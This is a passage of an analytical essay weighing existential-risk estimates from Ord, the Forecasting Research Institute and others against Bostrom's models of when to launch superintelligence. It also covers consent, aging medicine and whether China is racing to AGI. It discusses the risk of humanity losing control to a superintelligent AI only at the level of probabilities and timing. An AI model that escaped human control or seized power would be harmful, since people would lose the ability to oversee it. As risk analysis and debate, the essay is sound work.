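### Estimates of the human-made dangers

The best-known estimates come from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the total chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six. By this he meant extinction, or a collapse or tyranny from which humanity could never recover. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he said the chance would be one in three if people mostly went on ignoring the risks.

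In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for similar estimates. About half were experts, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Over four months they made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers and for writing persuasive explanations. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%.

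The table shows Ord's figures beside the superforecasters' medians, which Hadshar reports in a post written with the institute. The institute counted a human population below 5,000 as extinction.

| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
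| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.002% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.07% | 4% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | – |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | – | – |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and similar | 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.05% |
| Other known human-made dangers | 2% | – | – |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 3.3% | – | – |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.1% |
| All causes | 17% | 1% | 9% |

Ord's "other known" dangers include nanotechnology and permanent dystopia. Together with the unforeseen dangers, they make up well over half of the non-AI risk he estimates, and engineered pandemics make up most of the rest. Nuclear war and climate change, which people mention far more often, add very little.

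The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer estimates, collected from a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026, of the chance that some catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. If AI progresses rapidly, the median estimate is 15% from all causes, including 10% from AI, which leaves about 5% for everything else. If AI progresses slowly, the experts put the risk from AI at 2% and attribute roughly 30% of the total risk to it, which again leaves about 5% for everything else. Subtracting and dividing medians is crude, but the panel doesn't seem to expect rapid AI progress to reduce the other dangers much.

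### What the estimates imply

Ord's estimates of the risks other than AI combine to about 9% over the century (8.7% if the risks are independent). If an AI eliminated all of these risks and nothing else could reduce them, its own risk could be as high as 8.7% under the break-even formula. Ord estimated the risk from AI at 10%, which exceeds that limit even under these favorable assumptions.

The comparison is worse for AI than it looks, because Ord's 10% allows for the possibility that nobody builds it. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw about a 50% chance of people creating something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance of losing control of the future if they did, so the comparison should use the 20%.

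| Source of the estimates | Danger without AI | Break-even risk if AI removes all of it | Break-even risk if AI removes half | Estimated risk if people build AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 8.7% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 20% |
| Ord, other dangers three times higher | 25% | 25% | 14% | 20% |
| Tournament experts, extinction | about 3% | 3% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | about 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1% |
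| Superforecasters, over 10% killed | about 6% | 6% | 3% | at least 2.1% |

The tournament's figures for extinction if people build AI come from a follow-up survey that asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070.

The last row best supports Bostrom's argument. Superforecasters think nuclear war is the most likely cause of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and an AI that halved such dangers might be worth a 2% risk. But on the superforecasters' numbers, about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in fifty nuclear ones.

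All these estimates are weak. Ord wrote that each of his could easily be three times too high or too low, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* argues that even this range is too narrow. As the second row of the table shows, if the other risks are three times Ord's estimates and his AI estimate is right, an AI that removed them all would be worth building. But the other risks could also be much lower. Aird's (2020) database of such estimates includes one by James Fodor that puts the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, less than a ten-thousandth of Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from the same cause.

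The wording of a question can affect estimates of extinction risk as much as the evidence does. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates.

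The forecasting record so far doesn't show whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. That counts against the superforecasters' relative lack of concern about AI, but across all 38 questions, accuracy had almost no correlation with a person's views on long-term risk.

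The estimates agree more on the ranking of the dangers than on their probabilities. Ord, the experts and the superforecasters all rate AI as a likelier cause of extinction or permanent collapse than any other single danger. Fodor puts the risk from AI at 0.05%, but also rates it far above the risk from engineered pandemics. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of these people had read one another's work, and 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. Bostrom's argument works only for someone who is pessimistic about other technologies and not very worried about AI. That position is coherent, but tournament participants who feared one danger tended to fear the others as well.

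### Protection that doesn't need transformative AI

Engineered pandemics are the largest specific danger on Ord's list apart from AI, and he is hopeful about fairly ordinary defenses against them. *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) describes machines that sequence all the genetic material in a sample of waste water or airport air, and could detect a new virus before anyone had symptoms. Better filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could stop much of its spread indoors. These defenses work against unknown pathogens, require little effort from the public and would reduce colds and flu in the meantime. They are also hard to turn into weapons, unlike an AI with expertise in biology.

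Much more could be done to defend against biological weapons. In 2020, according to Wiblin and colleagues, the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. The same defenses would also help against natural pandemics, which are far more likely than extinction. In 2024 the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would kill about a million people or more within ten years.

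The claim is harder to defend for nuclear war because governments already know how to dismantle warheads, and the obstacle is political. Ord thinks the risk has risen since he wrote his book, because of the war in Ukraine, the likely end of limits on American and Russian arsenals, and the withdrawal of a foundation that supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear arms reduction. A superintelligent adviser might find a treaty that both sides would accept, but they would still have to trust the adviser and whoever built it. Replacing the foundation's money would be a much cheaper first step.

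Even if these defenses fall short and superintelligence is eventually needed, people still have to decide when to launch it. Bostrom cites a simple timing model by Binder (2021), in which waiting exposes humanity to background risk but gives researchers time to make AI safer. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the year's background risk. Ord's 8.7% a century is about 0.09% a year. If the chance of a safe launch were 80%, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the AI risk from 20% to 19.9%. If the background risk were three times greater, the delay would have to cut the AI risk to about 19.8%.

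For someone whose only aim is to avoid extinction, even slow progress on safety justifies waiting. The calculation assumes that the delay is used to make AI safer and that nobody more reckless launches first. It also leaves out the people who die of aging and disease in the meantime, who matter a great deal to Bostrom's own conclusion.

### Would faster growth shorten a "time of perils"?

The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a time of perils because humanity has become powerful much faster than it has become wise. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that economic growth could shorten this period, and he later developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell. As people get richer, extra spending improves their lives less and staying alive becomes more valuable to them, so they give up more consumption for safety. The annual risk rises as technology advances, then falls as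 safety spending catches up. Faster growth may increase the danger for a while, but it gets people through the worst years sooner.

For example, suppose humanity must pass through 200 years with a 0.1% risk each year. The total risk is 18%. If growth is twice as fast and the dangerous period lasts only 100 years, the total falls to 9.5%. AI could produce that growth, so building it could reduce the risk from everything else.

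The argument for speed works only if the danger depends on how long people live with a given level of technology, as it does with nuclear arsenals. If people instead had to make twenty dangerous inventions, each with a 1% chance of ending civilization when first used, the total risk would again be 18%. Making the inventions twice as quickly wouldn't reduce that risk, and might increase it if people had less time to prepare. Most of the danger Ord sees in superintelligence comes from creating it, so the argument doesn't apply to superintelligence, even though that is the technology expected to speed up progress.

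The argument also depends on rich societies spending money on safety. They spent little on it after Covid, which may have killed more than 25 million people. Ord calls Britain's later spending on pandemic defenses disappointingly weak, and America's worse.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's original model ties risk to consumption. That suits climate change, since people who consume more usually emit more, but the danger from engineered viruses comes from what people know how to make. Aschenbrenner's later version with Trammell partly addresses this objection by tying risk to the level of technology instead.

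Thorstad also points out that getting through the present period of danger is worth much only if the risk then falls very low. If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at one in six every century, humanity could expect to survive about five more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would add only one. Anyone who counts on a vast future therefore needs a reason to believe that the risk will drop to almost nothing and stay there. Supporters of AI can answer that the prospect of a superintelligence able to police every laboratory on Earth is the best such reason anyone has offered. They may be right, but a system that powerful could also impose the permanent dystopia that Ord counts among the existential catastrophes.

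### Using AI against threats that AI creates

AI itself creates some of the dangers it might prevent. Ord warns that language models are increasing the number of people who could learn to make a catastrophic pathogen. Supporters of AI development often reply that only better AI can protect people from such misuse.

Anthropic put this idea into practice in April 2026. It decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to selected organizations to secure their software, in a program called Project Glasswing. The reasoning is sensible if attackers will soon have similar models anyway, because defenders who get one first can fix flaws early, and each fix protects everyone who installs it.

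The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in its ability to find them. This is awkward for Glasswing because defenders most need to find flaws. Skill at exploiting them is most useful to attackers, although it also helps defenders decide which repairs are urgent.

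Being seven months ahead of the trend gives the chosen defenders a head start, but it also means a dangerous tool exists seven months sooner than people had reason to expect. The head start lasts only until attackers get access to a similar tool. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

The 2026 expert panel doesn't expect defenders to gain an advantage over attackers. Its median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 is $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Fraud accounts for much of these losses, and fixing software wouldn't prevent it.

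Bostrom applies similar reasoning to the final stage of development. He argues that if systems just short of AGI make the world more dangerous, any pause before launching AGI should be short. His own model gives this only modest support. Doubling the annual death rate during the pause, which would add about 200 million deaths a year at the present world population, shortens the optimal pause only a little.

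### What builders can justify by a danger they helped create

A laboratory that has let a virus escape should still help make the vaccine. Similarly, once dangerous models are in circulation, their makers should still help provide a defense, and their responsibility for the models is a reason for them to pay for it. This argument supports programs like Glasswing, which have a limited group of users and a defensive purpose, much better than it supports a general race to build more capable systems.

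Dangers that don't exist yet are different, because the builders can still decline to create them. Suppose the baseline risk is 10%, but four of those ten percentage points will arise only if companies keep improving their models in the years before transformative AI. Stopping that work would remove 40% of the baseline risk. If transformative AI would remove 50%, counting stopping as an alternative lowers the break-even risk from building it from 5.3% to about 1%. If companies don't consider stopping, they can cite the danger from each model as a reason to build the next one.

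A single company can remove only its own share of the four points. If its rivals would create nearly all of the danger anyway, stopping alone achieves little, and its break-even risk stays close to 5.3%.

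## The claim that every year of delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could cure disease and aging, each year without one would mean nearly that many preventable deaths. Andreessen warned against slowing AI for this reason, and Bostrom has developed the argument in a series of models.

Everyone now alive will die if medicine stays as it is, whereas a pandemic or a war might never happen. In the formula for break-even risk, b is therefore 100%, so it no longer limits the acceptable risk as it did in the other arguments. Bostrom objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette because people can simply decline to play that game. The heart patient in his analogy can't avoid risk by declining the operation, since each day without it carries a small risk of death, and those risks add up.

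### Launch now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, people launch superintelligence immediately or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, he supposes, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. One divided by 0.0007 is about 1,400, so people could expect another 1,400 years of life. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

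(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%.

That figure depends on the medical payoff. If success gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the cutoff would be 33%. But the cutoff stays high even if the larger payoff is unlikely. With a one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years and a nine-in-ten chance of 60, the average is 194 years and the cutoff is 79%. Most of that average comes from the small chance of 1,400 years, which is a good reason to be wary of the result. Bostrom himself notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately.

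Most people also care less about the distant future than about next year. If they discount each year by 3%, the 40 years they have now are worth about 18 years of life today, and the 1,400 are worth only 33. This lowers the cutoff from 97% to 44%. When readers complained that 1,400 was arbitrary, Bostrom agreed, but replied that his fuller models don't depend much on it. He is right, since at the same discount rate even a billion years would raise the cutoff only to 45%.

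Another reader pointed out that the model treats two different gambles as equal. In one, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years. In the other, 97% of people die for certain and the rest live 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second, yet anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should prefer it to the first, because it is certain to leave survivors. Bostrom answered that he never called a 97% risk acceptable and had only shown that life expectancy rises if the risk is lower than that. He also said people may object to the second gamble because it involves killing or because the outcomes are so unequal. Those replies are fair, but in making them he concedes that life expectancy is a poor guide to which risks people should take.

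### A rule for how long to wait

People can also launch later, when the technology is safer. Suppose each person alive now has a probability m of dying in any given year, a launch has a probability P of killing everyone, and safety research reduces P by a fraction s each year. If people would live so long after a successful launch that the years before it hardly count, all that matters to each person is their chance of living to see such a launch.

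Waiting another year reduces that chance by m(1 − P), because the person might die in a year when a launch would have succeeded. It also raises the chance by sP, the amount by which the AI risk falls. Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal:

sP = m(1 − P), or P / (1 − P) = m / s.

For example, the risk might start at 50% and fall by 10% a year (s). Bostrom sets m at 1/40, or 2.5%, because people have 40 years of life left on average. Then m/s is 0.25, so P is 20%. The risk takes about 9 years to fall to 20%. Bostrom's own formula, which also counts the years before the launch, gives 9.4 years.

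Very slow and very fast safety progress both favor an earlier launch. If the risk fell by 1% a year, waiting would be worthwhile only if the initial risk were above 71%, so people facing a 50% risk would launch at once. If it fell by 50% a year, they would wait about 3.4 years and launch at a 5% risk.

Bostrom's value for m, 2.5%, would be correct if people had the same chance of dying every year, but most people die old. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% of the world's population a year, less than a third of the rate in his model. With m at 0.75%, the rule gives a wait of nearly 20 years and a launch at 7% risk. The best wait is somewhat shorter, because people alive today would grow older in the meantime and their death rate would rise, but it is still well above 9 years. So even someone who counts only the interests of existing people has reason to be more patient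 than Bostrom's simple model implies.

The best time to launch also depends on whose death rate one uses. An 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying this year would want to launch within about three years, at an AI risk of nearly 40%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes AI would give everyone, so for decades they would lose almost nothing by waiting. They would do best to wait until their late forties, when the AI risk would be about 3%.

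Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to prefer an earlier date than others do, and argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore hurry more. Someone could reply that the young have the stronger claim because a person who reaches 70 has had a full life, but Bostrom doubts that this holds if medicine can restore youth. He notes that even without such medicine, more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health.

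### Discounting, better lives and caution

The table shows three cases under Bostrom's models, each of which adds an assumption to the model above it.

| Assumptions | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Launch now |
| With a 3% discount rate | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 29 years |
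| With life after AI twice as good | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years | Launch now |
| With an aversion to risk | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 4.4 years |

Discounting delays the launch because it shrinks the value of centuries far in the future but barely reduces the weight given to dying soon in an AI catastrophe. If life after AI would be much better as well as longer, discounting can instead bring the launch forward, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Once that life is good enough, though, people mainly want to maximize their chance of reaching it, and making it ten thousand times better would hardly change the launch date.

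The last row assumes that each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from studies of how people value their own survival. This assumption makes them only slightly more cautious, and in the middle column they still launch at a risk of 21%.

The right-hand column is the least stable. The best date ranges from now to 29 years from now, depending on assumptions that reasonable people disagree about. This is a good reason to follow Bostrom's advice not to fixate on the exact numbers.

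### Why he would hurry first and pause later

All these models assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers could then examine the actual system and use it in their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5 or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

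Suppose AGI is available now and the risk is 50%. The risk falls to 35% after 3.6 months and to 26% a year after that. If progress then slows to 5% a year, the waiting rule with Bostrom's death rate favors launching at any risk below about 33%, so the pause ends after 1.3 years. His full model gives the same result.

This is why he advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In this example, the pause ends with a one-in-four chance that everyone dies, so the advice is less moderate than it sounds.

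The advice to hurry is riskier still. Suppose AGI would normally take ten years, during which safety improves by 5% a year. With the same pause at the end, people would launch in 11.3 years at a risk of 16%. If the model lets them speed up development, the best course is to get AGI immediately, pause, and launch in 1.3 years at a risk of 26%. They accept ten more percentage points of extinction risk to have the benefits a decade sooner. The model also assumes that rushing doesn't make the first AGI more dangerous, although a hurried project might well skip precautions. The burst of rapid progress is Bostrom's conjecture, and no one has measured it.

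Tests can improve the decision. In another model, nobody knows at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. Researchers test the system each time they reduce its risk by a fifth. A system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time, so one result is weak evidence, but repeated failures are a strong warning. If AGI is five years away and safety progress is fairly quick, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In a scenario where AGI is available now, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk, because people stop waiting once a system has passed several tests. Bostrom stresses that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

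He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, since that ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, too short for the 1.3-year pause in the example, and competition makes a longer pause hard to arrange.

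### The same rule for humanity as a whole

Everything so far takes the person-affecting view. The philosopher Pummer explains its appeal in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* with an imaginary button that would bring a woman named Eve into existence for 60 happy years. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists and so cannot complain. On the person-affecting view, the happiness she would have had creates no duty to press it. Similarly, if humanity died out, the billions of people who would have been born later could not complain.

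On the impersonal view, the loss of those people is most of what makes extinction bad. Ordinary deaths are still tragic, but new generations replace the people who die, which can't happen after extinction. The waiting rule should therefore use the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI, which is about 0.1% on Ord's estimates. With progress of 10% a year, m/s is now 0.01. If the starting risk is 50%, people should wait about 39 years, until the AI risk is down to 1%.

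| Launch | AI risk | Chance that a person alive now sees a successful launch | Chance that humanity survives to and through the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 9 years | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| After 39 years | 1% | 37% | 95% |

The last two rows differ only in whose survival people are trying to protect. Waiting the extra 30 years raises humanity's chance of survival by 16 percentage points but lowers the average living person's by 27 points, equivalent to more than two billion people missing the cure. The actual loss would be smaller, because the third column uses Bostrom's 2.5% death rate, which is higher than the real one.

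The size of the disagreement depends on how fast safety improves. If the risk falls by 50% a year, someone with the person-affecting view waits about 3.4 years and someone with the impersonal view waits about 8. If it falls by 1% a year, the first launches now at a 50% risk, while the second waits 170 years. Faster safety research would therefore do more than further philosophy to settle this dispute.

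Bostrom himself made the best-known case for patience in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that a civilization spread among the stars could last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of that time. The delay would therefore be worth accepting if it reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, calls this argument the intellectual foundation of the view that AI's risks to human existence outweigh ordinary concerns.

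Each view has implications that most of its supporters would find hard to accept. In the online discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper, a critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned as the paper does, they would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and people today might never have been born. The same critic asked how a politician would react if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out happy lives. Almost anyone would call that a catastrophe, yet the person-affecting view has trouble explaining why. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones, whom they often leave in debt. That is true, but governments still give future people some weight, while the person-affecting view gives them none.

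The impersonal view has the opposite difficulty. If trillions of possible people count as much as real ones, the eight billion now alive count for almost nothing by comparison, and almost any sacrifice of them could be justified. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls expressing this worry in a 2016 book. Bostrom had calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives, and Häggström felt "extremely uneasy" that politicians might take such a claim literally. He now says the same, more forcefully, about Bostrom's case for speed.

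### Charles Jones on growth and extinction

Jones, the economist who developed the Empty Planet model, studies a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI makes people richer but doesn't lengthen their lives. A planner decides how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year.

The planner should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth the risk. A 10% gain in consumption justifies a 1% risk of death only while a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts with a ratio of about six, and the ratio rises as people get richer, as in Aschenbrenner's argument about growth and safety.

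How fast the ratio rises depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Suppose it is worth half as much to them when their income doubles. The ratio then goes from six to ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold, so the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33% chance of extinction. If doubling income instead cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, consumption has to grow by only 57%, and the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Economists consider both assumptions reasonable, so we can't tell from the argument from wealth alone whether a large risk is justified.

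Longer life changes the result because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra dollars. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk rises greatly when Jones's model also allows AI to lower death rates. If AI did nothing but permanently halve the death rate, it would double life expectancy, and the cutoff in Bostrom's go/no-go model would be 50%. The argument for accepting a large risk from AI is therefore much weaker when the expected benefit is wealth rather than longer life.

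### Who agreed to the operation?

A heart patient decides for himself whether to have surgery, but nobody has asked the people whom an AI launch might kill. Häggström thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would go too far, since that would amount to a ban. But he considers the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable condition for the most momentous action in history. He complains that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent", and calls the omission shockingly elitist.

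When a reader of the paper raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision no matter who makes it, as a doctor's figures can inform a patient. He also expects the process that settles the matter to fall short of ideal legitimacy, and thinks it useful to ask how people might nudge it.

The reply works for the paper as analysis, but it doesn't help a company that wants to use the paper as permission. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even when the surgeon knows the operation would lengthen the patient's life, and many of the people AI would affect are young and healthy and would rather wait. Majority consent also has a problem, because a majority could vote for a delay that kills the old or a launch that risks the lives of the young. But a vote would at least make people state those conflicts openly.

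Häggström also distrusts Bostrom's disclaimers. Bostrom says the person-affecting view is not necessarily correct, and that he wants to examine it separately as one element of a more complicated ethics, as philosophers often do. Häggström replies that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis and postpone the other. The paper's wording gives Häggström some support, because its conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this is so only if future generations don't count.

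### What people want for their children and the world

Bostrom mostly measures how long and how well people would live. People also want other things, such as a good life for their children and a world that continues after them. Häggström thinks few ordinary people would accept a 20% or even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that most would find the idea absurd.

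Bostrom says an old woman might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more time ahead of them, but they might want an earlier one for her sake. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That is plausible within a family whose members are all alive, but it fails for people who are not yet born. A wish to delay for their sake is not offset by a wish on behalf of the dead, whom an earlier launch cannot help. Bostrom accepts that people may want the world not to end, but says this belongs in an analysis of extinction risk, which he has left for later.

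Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much later launch. One reader reprogrammed Bostrom's basic model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best launch date for existing people is 8 months away, and they can expect about 1,120 more years of life. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years. The longer wait cuts the risk at launch from 19% to 6%, according to Bostrom's formula.

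Life expectancy changes very little near its highest point, so a long delay past the date that maximizes it requires only a small sacrifice. For the first few years after that date, the extra deaths and the gains in safety nearly balance. Someone who is unsure which ethical view is right can therefore favor a delay that makes future generations a good deal safer, with little loss to people alive now.

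### Medicine that makes waiting cheaper

Bostrom's slogan that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence assumes that medicine never improves much without it. Better medicine would lower the death rate, m, and so justify a longer wait. Under the waiting rule, people facing a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year would wait about 9 years at Bostrom's 2.5% death rate and launch when the risk reached 20%. If treatments halved that death rate, they would wait about 15 years and launch at 11%. If treatments cut the 2.5% rate by 90%, they would wait about 30 years and launch at 2%.

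The prospect of treatments that slow aging could be enough to justify a longer delay. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might then choose to wait 50 years to launch AGI, because that wait would carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does today.

A reader asked Bostrom why he had modeled safety progress in detail but never estimated how likely longevity treatments are. He gave no number, but replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world, and that a war or pandemic could kill people while they waited. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he takes as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

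Those are good reasons not to count on a cure for aging soon, but they don't justify leaving the possibility out of the main calculation. If there is a one-in-four chance that medicine will halve the death rate within a decade, people who launch today at a 50% risk give up that chance along with the safety research they could have done in the meantime. Narrow medical AI could also save some of the 62 million people who die each year, and could do so without adding to the risk from superintelligence, provided developers keep it from helping anyone design a pathogen.

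## The claim that a rival country will build it first

Bostrom assumes in his timing models that people can choose when to launch. Those who fear a rival deny this, because someone else may launch first if careful developers wait. They almost always name China as the rival.

In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic makes the case more carefully than the politicians who talk of enslavement. It argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent, are "not far behind" on model intelligence, and mainly lack computing power. It worries about the Chinese Communist Party in particular, as the regime "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism". The Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents, hack foreign governments and strengthen its army. OpenAI has claimed that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on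 Chinese technology and politics.

The claim is right only if three predictions are all true: that China is trying to build transformative AI, that it could succeed without American help, and that its lead would last and be catastrophic. If the first has a 50% chance of being true, and each of the others has a 50% chance given that the earlier ones are true, the whole claim has a 12.5% chance of being right.

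### Is China trying?

The Chinese government has adopted AGI as a goal without treating it as urgent. In its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, it promises to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and a People's Daily article explained it that way after the Politburo used it in 2023. But as Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the new plan lists general-purpose models separately, so this time the term probably does mean AGI. Still, the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and the government's agenda for 2026 prioritizes concrete targets for using AI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested but not convinced.

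China's chip policy also suggests that Beijing doesn't believe the first country to reach AGI will rule the world. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes how Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, after Washington had agreed to allow them, in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that held this belief would be unlikely to turn away chips that could help it reach AGI sooner. It might do so if it expected a contest lasting decades and didn't want to depend on an American supplier.

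Some company heads are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, calls AGI his company's "ultimate goal", and in early 2025 Alibaba committed $52.4 billion over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure. By comparison, the four largest American cloud companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone. The reason Wu gave in ChinaTalk was commercial, and he did not mention world domination. He argued that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so a system that could do most of what people do would create the largest industry on Earth. American executives say much the same. A company can want AGI for the money, but a Chinese company that built it would find it hard to keep the technology from the Party.

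Wu also thinks that AI can't keep improving itself by studying what people have written. It would have to learn from the physical world, through robots and other machines, until it could rebuild its own training systems. Many leading Chinese scientists agree that AGI needs a body. If they are right, progress will be slower than the sudden, software-driven leap that American laboratories expect. Qian notes that the theory conveniently suits China, which has many factories and too few chips.

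Yet some Chinese laboratories are already doing what Silicon Valley would call self-improvement. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. It also reported that the system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither organization used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and Qian warns that analysts who search Chinese documents for American vocabulary will miss such work.

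In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate on whether China was racing to AGI and awarded it to the skeptic. It said a radical centralization of resources or a new tone in public statements could change the verdict. The Five-Year Plan changed the tone slightly, but Qian still sees a movement led by scientists and companies rather than a Manhattan Project. Someone who believes China is racing should expect the government to gather its scattered chips into a few enormous clusters, while a skeptic should expect most of the money to keep going to robots, factories and phones.

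### How far behind are Chinese models?

On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

In July 2026, America's lead in AI seemed to vanish. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at coding the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

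By December the gap between American and Chinese models looked wider than it had in January. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that American models held all of the top ten places in the ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model was 18 points behind the leader, compared with four in January.

Part of that change came from the test. In late October Artificial Analysis added harder software engineering, scientific research and more unpublished questions. *美国大模型为何再度領先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), by the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), reports that a Kimi model that ranked fourth on the old version came twelfth on the new one. But Huxiu also found that the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score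 by one. The dates suggest that all of this growth was measured on the new version. Still, a month is a short time, and American companies released an unusual number of models during it.

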